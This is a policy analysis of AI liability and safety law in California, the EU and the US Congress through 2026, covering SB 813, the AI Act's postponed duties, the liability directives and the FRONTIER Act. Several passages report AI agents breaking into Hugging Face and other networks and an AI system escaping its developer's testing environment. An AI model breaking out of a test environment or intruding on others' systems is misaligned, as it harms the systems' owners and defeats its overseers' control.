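| March 2025 | A complete defence for certified AI, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | No protection among the bill's listed provisions |
| September 2026 (law) | The right to offer an audit as evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |

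The most important change came in May. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a presumption that covered only developers and that a victim could overcome with evidence the court found contrary to it. Victims who sue for negligence already have to show a lack of reasonable care, so the presumption would have added little to their burden. It also would not have been a defense to a strict-liability claim, in which the developer's care does not matter.

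By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the protection among the bill's provisions, although a note on court costs still mentioned the presumption. By then, TechNet was complaining that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill that month by 31 votes to 7.

The bill's supporters and opponents had changed by the time the Assembly considered it. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lists Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children Now and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters. Encode and the Secure AI Project said they would support the bill if its author made further amendments. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Consumer Attorneys were no longer listed as opponents, but TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still were.

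The committee added the clause about evidence, which resembles SB 1047's clause on developers' safety protocols. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate gave final approval with no votes against. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors, now called independent verification organizations. These organizations may not accept fees that depend on their findings, and developers do not have to hire one. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable, and passing an audit does not protect it from liability. The clause about evidence probably changes little because courts could already consider such evidence, as the Consumer Attorneys had argued. It may help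 some victims, since a critical audit could show that a company knew about a danger and released its model anyway.

### Which laws both camps supported

AB 316 and SB 813 are general rules that leave most existing liability law unchanged. AB 316 removes a single defence, and SB 813 sets out how courts should treat a kind of evidence that may not exist for several years. SB 243 did more for injured people than either bill by creating a right to sue over companion chatbots.

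SB 813 is the better evidence of agreement between the two camps, since groups concerned with children and groups concerned with catastrophic risk both supported it in 2026. But they did so only after Senator Jerry McNerney had removed its protection from lawsuits, and the remaining provisions were voluntary. Supporters of audits in either camp had reason to accept a modest start after losing mandatory audits in 2025. McNerney called the bill the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation and said it carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel.

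The two camps also resisted liability shields, mostly in separate campaigns, with each camp opposing the shield for the harms it worried about. The Children's Advocacy Institute and consumer lawyers opposed the original SB 813, which would have blocked ordinary injury claims. Anthropic and the Secure AI Project opposed SB 3444, which would mainly have blocked claims over catastrophes. Neither bill offered one camp anything in return for accepting the other's loss.

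Congress could still arrange such a trade. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the Trump White House, said in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, an article reposted by McNerney's office, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and even Meta could probably agree on a common position. He thought the industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shielded developers from most legal liability. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 makes this look harder than Ball suggested. But Fernandez objected to a shield against "all liability", so the company might accept a narrower one with stricter conditions.

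## The European Union: delayed duties and two liability directives

American legislators mostly dealt with present-day harms and catastrophic risk in separate laws. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers both. It puts one set of duties on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and another on developers of the most capable general models. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for sensitive uses and left those for general models in force. The distraction hypothesis would predict this outcome, but so would other explanations.

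### Two sets of duties in one law

The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* lists the main duties for such systems: managing risks, governing data, keeping logs and technical documents, providing for human oversight and assessing compliance with the Act. These duties depend on what a system does, so they apply even to a small program that ranks CVs.

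The second set of duties depends on the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. The legal definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

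The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, included no rules for general-purpose models in its April 2021 draft. The draft classified AI by use, and a general-purpose model has no single use, so a developer could have sold a flawed model and left its customers with all the duties. In December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, the national governments proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of these systems.

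People on both sides of the American dispute over present-day harms and catastrophic risk wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for this. In April 2023, weeks after criticising the institute's pause letter, Timnit Gebru joined Amba Kak, Alex Hanna and others in a policy brief that also opposed exempting such AI. They thought general-purpose models had already caused harm, and that regulating only applications would let developers escape responsibility.

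The main resistance to binding rules on general-purpose models came from governments with AI companies to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators compromised that December on light duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

The new duties did not clearly displace anything. Hiring, credit and policing were on the Commission's original list of high-risk uses and stayed there. Parliament also won a requirement that public bodies and some companies, including lenders, assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Negotiators weakened the high-risk rules in places, for example by letting a company exempt a system it judges to pose no significant risk, but this helps businesses and does nothing about catastrophes. General-purpose models took up much of the final talks, so they may have competed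 with the high-risk rules for negotiators' time.

At least one provision addresses both present-day harms and catastrophic risk. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. A firm that sells a hiring tool based on someone else's model needs this information to meet its own duties for high-risk systems.

### Which risks the Code of Practice puts first

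The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice setting out how developers could meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers may comply in other ways. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

Different risks competed directly for places on the list of those that every developer must assess. The drafters "seesawed" over the definition of systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and early drafts had included the infringement of fundamental rights. The drafters had sorted risks into two tiers from the beginning, but in the third draft, of March 2025, they changed the second tier from "additional" to "optional", as an opinion article in Tech Policy Press pointed out.

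*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation, complained that the draft made it voluntary to address child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI and human rights and took part in the drafting, objected that addressing discrimination and privacy violations had also become optional.

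The legal dispute was about what makes a risk "specific" to advanced capabilities. A small, old model can rank job applicants unfairly, so discrimination does not obviously qualify. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, answered in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's recitals mention bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. The drafters' reading fits the word "specific" better, although CDT has a point, since the definition's reference to fundamental rights would mean little if no risk to those rights could qualify.

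In the final Code of July 2025, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Each developer lists risks that its model could pose, analyses them and decides which are systemic. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, which it can't do for cyberattacks.

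For each of the four mandatory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must not release a model while it judges any identified systemic risk unacceptable.

Rights groups thus recovered some of what they had lost in the third draft. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, praised the final Code for its clearer and more comprehensive approach to systemic risk.

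The Code's rules on incidents cover harms to individuals more explicitly. A developer that learns its model's involvement led to a death, directly or indirectly, has 10 days to report it. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide would therefore be reportable, although it would probably not meet the definition of any of the four mandatory risks.

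The Code is the best European evidence of competition between the two concerns, because its drafters ranked catastrophic risks above present-day harms in the same text. It is less clear that they did so out of fear of catastrophe. CDT noted that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had also chaired, recognised privacy as a systemic risk. Developers had their own reason to want a short list of mandatory risks, since each one means more tests.

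The experts who chaired the drafting also wanted the Commission to enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. They had assumed that five to 15 companies would have to comply, and worried that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for its work on the Act as a whole. Because they were asking for a larger total, the safety unit need not have competed with other work on the Act for staff.

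### What the EU postponed in 2026

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, in what became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The table shows what happened to the main provisions.

| Duty or ban | Who mainly has to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Employers, lenders, public bodies and their suppliers | Postponed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
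| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | Manufacturers | Postponed 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | Companies throughout the economy | Applied from 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Companies that sell or use image generators | Apply from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A small number of developers | Remained in force |

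The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns against describing the EU's changes to the Act only as a delay, because the EU also increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten. It also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their AI agents.

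If the two concerns were competing, one would expect the EU to have strengthened its rules on catastrophic risk at the expense of those on present-day harms. The delay to the hiring and credit rules fits this, but the new bans on fake nudes and child abuse images do not, because both are present-day harms. The rules on chatbots and deepfakes do not fit either, because they still applied from August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

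The wish to limit industry's costs explains more of the table. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendments aimed to reduce the regulatory burden and fix acknowledged problems in implementing the Act. The high-risk duties affect many ordinary businesses. Leaseurope, which represents companies that lease cars and equipment, was among those announcing the new dates. By contrast, the systemic-risk duties apply to a few developers, most of them American, and the bans impose no costs on companies that don't intend to make such images.

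Cost is only a partial explanation. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those on general-purpose models. They got a delay only for the high-risk duties. Timing may account for some of the difference, because the rules on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, while most of the high-risk duties had yet to start. The standards for high-risk systems were also late, so some businesses would have had to comply without knowing exactly how.

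Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, also opposed new liability rules for AI companies in October 2026. Those rules would have covered harm from the most advanced models. Her opposition suggests that she wanted less regulation in general, and had not accepted weaker rules on bias in order to get stronger ones on catastrophe.

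The result was still unequal. If biased software rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person will have to rely on older equality and data-protection laws, while people worried about catastrophic risk lost no comparable protection. The amendments did make it easier for companies to check for bias, though they postponed the duties that would have required those checks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an extension of the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, for example, to find out whether its software treats them differently.

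### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to fill this gap. A directive is an EU law that each member state must turn into national law.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue over carelessness. Suppose a program ranks a woman's job application low because of her sex, and the company selling it never checked the training data for bias. She might be able to prove that the company was careless, but it would be much harder to prove that this carelessness caused the low ranking, because she can't see how the program works.

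Under the proposal, a court would have presumed this link if she showed that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the program's output, and that the output had caused her loss. The company could have rebutted the presumption with its own evidence. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

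The duty in the directive's first step would often have come from the Act's high-risk requirements, which the EU later postponed. An applicant suing in early 2027 would therefore have had to find a duty in some other law.

Technology trade associations wanted the proposal dropped, arguing that the AI Act and the other directive were enough. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative MEP who drafted one committee's opinion on it, called it premature. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal in Parliament, wanted to keep it and criticised the Commission when it announced the withdrawal in February 2025. The Commission said it saw no prospect of an agreement. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

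This decision fits the cost explanation better than the Omnibus does, because it set back both concerns. The presumption would have helped the rejected applicant, but it could also have helped a hospital whose network an AI agent had broken into, since the proposal did not limit claims to individuals.

Italy has since adopted similar rules. Mondaq reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation, access to evidence and a way to claim directly from the defendant's insurer.

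### The directive that survived

The EU adopted the other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It keeps manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Software counts as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet. American courts have decided that question only case by case. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product, and that a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploited a weakness in its product.

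Much of the directive is about proof. If a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three further presumptions:

- A court may presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.
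- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court may presume that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court may presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the victim shows that they are likely.

The last of these comes closest to what the withdrawn directive offered, but it helps only people whose losses the surviving directive covers.

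| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Carelessness or other fault | A defect, whether or not anyone was careless |
| Who can claim | People and organisations | People only |
| What a court may presume | That the fault caused the AI's output | A defect, causation or both |
| Losses covered | Whatever national law on fault covers, which can include discrimination | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used only for work |
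| Losses left out | Those that national law leaves out | Discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss, unless they lead to a loss that is covered |

Pure economic loss is a loss of money without any injury or damage to property, such as the wages a rejected applicant never earned. The directive therefore gives the woman in the example no claim, unless the rejection caused her a recognised psychiatric illness. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could claim under it. So could a patient injured when an AI agent disabled a hospital's equipment, though the hospital itself could not.

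The division here is between physical or psychological injury and other kinds of loss, and present-day harms fall on both sides. The same law benefited people worried about chatbots and people worried about catastrophes, but victims of discrimination lost the directive designed partly for them.

The directive has two gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. It covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not apply if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Most countries are also keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, though Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft law does not allow it. A frontier developer might use this defence if its model had a dangerous ability that no existing test could have revealed.

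Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and at least four had passed laws by early that month. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists Lithuania as unfinished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the act the Lithuanian parliament adopted. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a manufacturer's software suppliers.

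Many others were likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country puts the directive into law, people there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Even where the new rules are in place, they cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so many claims over older chatbots will remain under rules from 1985.

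### Calls to bring liability back

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Such incidents revived interest in the withdrawn directive and, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, raised the question of who should pay for harm that a system causes before its commercial release. On her podcast, where Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was also a guest, the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal had left.

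Parliament debated the subject on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover AI testing and development. She told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump. Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, although the EU had just postponed part of the act. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), the Commission defended the withdrawal.

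Worry about AI agents had thus drawn new attention to a proposal originally meant to help people such as rejected job applicants. Whether those people would benefit depends on how broad a new law is. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework might help a hospital recover its losses from such an attack, but it would not help an applicant rejected by biased software.

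## Congress in 2026: a federal law for catastrophic risk only?

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, and failed both times. In 2026 members of both parties discussed a narrower bargain. Congress would regulate catastrophic risk, and states could no longer do so but could still make rules to protect children. The terms changed several times during the year.

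| Proposal | Federal rules for frontier developers | State laws it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Safety plans and audits | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Safety plans, audits and emergency orders | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate talks, September | A duty of care, government auditors and a power to block releases | Laws on certain risks, such as help with biological weapons |
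| Revision of the FRONTIER Act, November | Similar to July, with more incident reporting | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

### The drafts of March and June

On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the same framework, as AP summarised it, officials called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, but none of these requests was about catastrophic risk.

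Marsha Blackburn, who had backed out of the 2025 deal with Cruz, published a much broader draft the same month. It combined a duty of care for AI developers with rules on children's online safety, protection for artists, and preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The draft offered something to nearly every group that had fought the 2025 ban, but anyone who disliked one part had a reason to oppose the whole bill. The senators who negotiated that autumn worked on a much narrower proposal.

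On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits and the ban on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

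That ban covered more than catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Watermarks were one of the few measures that both the signatories of the 2023 pause letter and their critics had supported. Her office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's lawyers, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, expected laws on companion chatbots to survive because the draft left states free to regulate AI systems after their release.

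Many of the groups that had fought the 2025 ban opposed this one too. Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 130 groups, including SEIU, Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress's education fund, cited chatbots that had pushed minors towards suicide, deepfake pornography, and automated decisions about health and jobs. Many laws against these harms concern the use of AI, so the draft was meant to leave them in place.

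State lawmakers did not trust that distinction. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, was among them. Their concern was fair, because a company could describe a rule about how its chatbot answers a suicidal teenager as a rule about how it trains the chatbot, and a judge might agree. LawAI had raised a similar worry about the child-safety exception in the Cruz–Blackburn deal.

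Groups worried about catastrophic risk also rejected the draft, even though it included the outside audits they had lost in California and New York. Brad Carson of ARI said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

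Steinhauser's refusal is good evidence of an alliance, since he turned down federal rules on his own group's main concern and cited other groups' concerns as a reason. But his group may also have hoped for stricter state laws on catastrophic risk than Congress was offering, so the evidence is not conclusive. Labour's position was simpler. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, said in a statement that any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

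*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names two technology trade associations, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. The leaders of a House commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte.

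### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take away

Obernolte and Trahan split up the Great American AI Act instead of introducing it as a single bill, which would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the rules on catastrophic risk in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

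People still confuse the June draft with the FRONTIER Act. Keith reports that at a debate in December, Fiefia criticised a three-year ban in the Act, but only the June draft had that limit. The table compares California's SB 53 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a safety framework must contain | Subjects set by law, but the developer decides what to promise | Minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official |
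| Outside audits | None | Yearly for large developers, plus continuing assessment for the largest |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend its development, release or internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Who can seek penalties | California's Attorney General | The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |

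People worried about catastrophic risk would gain a good deal from this bill. An emergency order could cover an unreleased model, whereas people can usually sue only after a model has hurt someone. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of imminent risk.

But the bill would also bar everyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the Commerce Secretary chose not to act.

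The standard for the largest developers may also be weaker than it sounds. Licensed auditors would assess whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A model with a real chance of causing a disaster could therefore pass if the auditors expected large enough benefits. The bill would also limit lawsuits against these auditors over a catastrophe. Someone who was seriously injured could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct, and a hospital that had only lost money could not sue one at all.

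In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. The bill's savings clause preserves four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
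- rules on the use or deployment of AI, such as consumer-protection and civil rights laws, if they put no duties on developers over how they build or release models
- laws protecting minors from harm by AI, including rules on self-harm, sexual content and age checks
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

A family suing over a chatbot would therefore probably keep its negligence and product liability claims. The clause would have blocked most of the frontier AI provisions in Utah's HB 286, but probably not its child protection plans.

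The ban on state incident-reporting rules is broader than a bargain about catastrophic risk requires. It covers reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase that isn't limited to disasters. A state could still make OpenAI report ChatGPT's role in a child's suicide, because the bill exempts laws protecting minors. It is less clear whether a state could require the same for an adult's suicide. OpenAI could argue that this would impose a new duty on a developer, while the state could reply that it was regulating a company's deployment of a chatbot. Most of the coordinated cases against OpenAI with publicly available details involve adults.

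Another weakness is that the new Commerce official could raise the thresholds for covered developers but not lower them. The bill could therefore miss dangerous smaller models, a complaint Newsom had also made about SB 1047.

### What the break-ins changed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. The sponsors had published similar rules in June, so the break-in did not prompt the bill, but it gave them a real incident to cite.

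In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writes that his resignation largely motivated a Senate bill then under negotiation. This probably overstates his influence. In the report that LaCasse cites, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote that companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. Coxon's warning more likely sped up the senators' work than prompted it.

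The break-ins and the warnings made loss of control part of the ordinary business of Congress. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties, whose speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. ARI and CDT, which campaigns for digital rights, led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House how it was reviewing frontier models before release.

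Legislators also responded with liability bills. Crowell & Moring describe two: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. The bills address both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, because victims could sue whether an agent had broken into one company's network or carried out a much larger attack.

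### The Senate talks

Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. Reuters reported on 11 September that they had discussed a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government might also gain the power to block a model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would not be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

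Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

These ideas were similar to the central provisions of SB 1047, which California's main business groups had fought. Two years later, the Senate's Republican leader was discussing a federal version. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race.

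A federal duty of care might not help anyone sue. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary would enforce it and mentioned no private right of action. Even so, victims of a catastrophe might cite the duty in a negligence case, as some families suing OpenAI have cited California's law against encouraging suicide. A duty limited to catastrophic risks would be of little use to those families, because the death of one user would fall outside it.

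The talks stalled within days, partly because the House was due to sit for only one week before the elections on 3 November, and the Senate for three. The negotiators also disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Cruz described the aim as dealing with "biological or nuclear threats", whereas Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test models more generally. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also made her concerns public.

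President Trump was also an obstacle. On 14 September he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill. His resistance probably mattered more than the calendar, since senators have less reason to make difficult compromises over a bill they expect the president to reject.

By 16 September the window for passing a bill before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass, without a formal vote, his bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. He thought a larger AI bill was impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. Obernolte was more hopeful, and told an audience that the House might vote in December on a package combining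 his bills. By early December there was no sign of such a vote.

### Did chatbot bills lose their place?

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, mainly to keep companion chatbots away from minors. Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on it. One could take this as evidence for the distraction hypothesis, especially because Hawley spent part of September investigating AI agents instead of chatbots.

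But the catastrophic-risk bills did not get floor votes either. In September Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor". Showing that the GUARD Act lost its place to a catastrophic-risk bill would require evidence that Senate leaders had planned a vote on it and then dropped the plan, and no such evidence has come to light.

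On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, direct regulators to protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. Lau and colleagues report that party leaders in the House wanted to add limits on exports of AI chips to the annual defence bill. Neither subject has much to do with chatbots, and neither bill would directly make frontier models safer. If other concerns crowded out the GUARD Act after the elections, electricity prices and competition with China are at least as likely to have done so as fear of extinction.

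### Who would accept the bargain?

OpenAI came closest to endorsing the exchange in public. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". He also said the company would support state laws that strengthened AI safety, so he was not asking states to stop regulating AI altogether.

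Other technology companies have less to gain from the FRONTIER Act, because the three laws that its sponsors mean to displace apply to only a few companies. The bill would give little of what it wants to CCIA, the trade association that opposed several of California's bills. CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. At the December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained of conflicting state rules on checking users' ages, which the bill's savings clause would leave in place.

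Among state legislators, Fiefia most clearly supports dividing the work this way. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and he opposes broad preemption. Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy organisation, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law case by case, without a general ban on state rules.

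The bargain could also divide the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban. Transformer had argued that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed, because child-safety groups and artists would have had much less to lose. Unions and young people's groups did oppose the June draft alongside people worried about catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against Transformer's argument, because the draft's ban covered every state law on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban, which explicitly protects children's laws, would be a better test, but Trahan began to rewrite it before the House could vote.

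On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, she published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption". The federal law would override only weaker state laws, so states could keep or pass more protective ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

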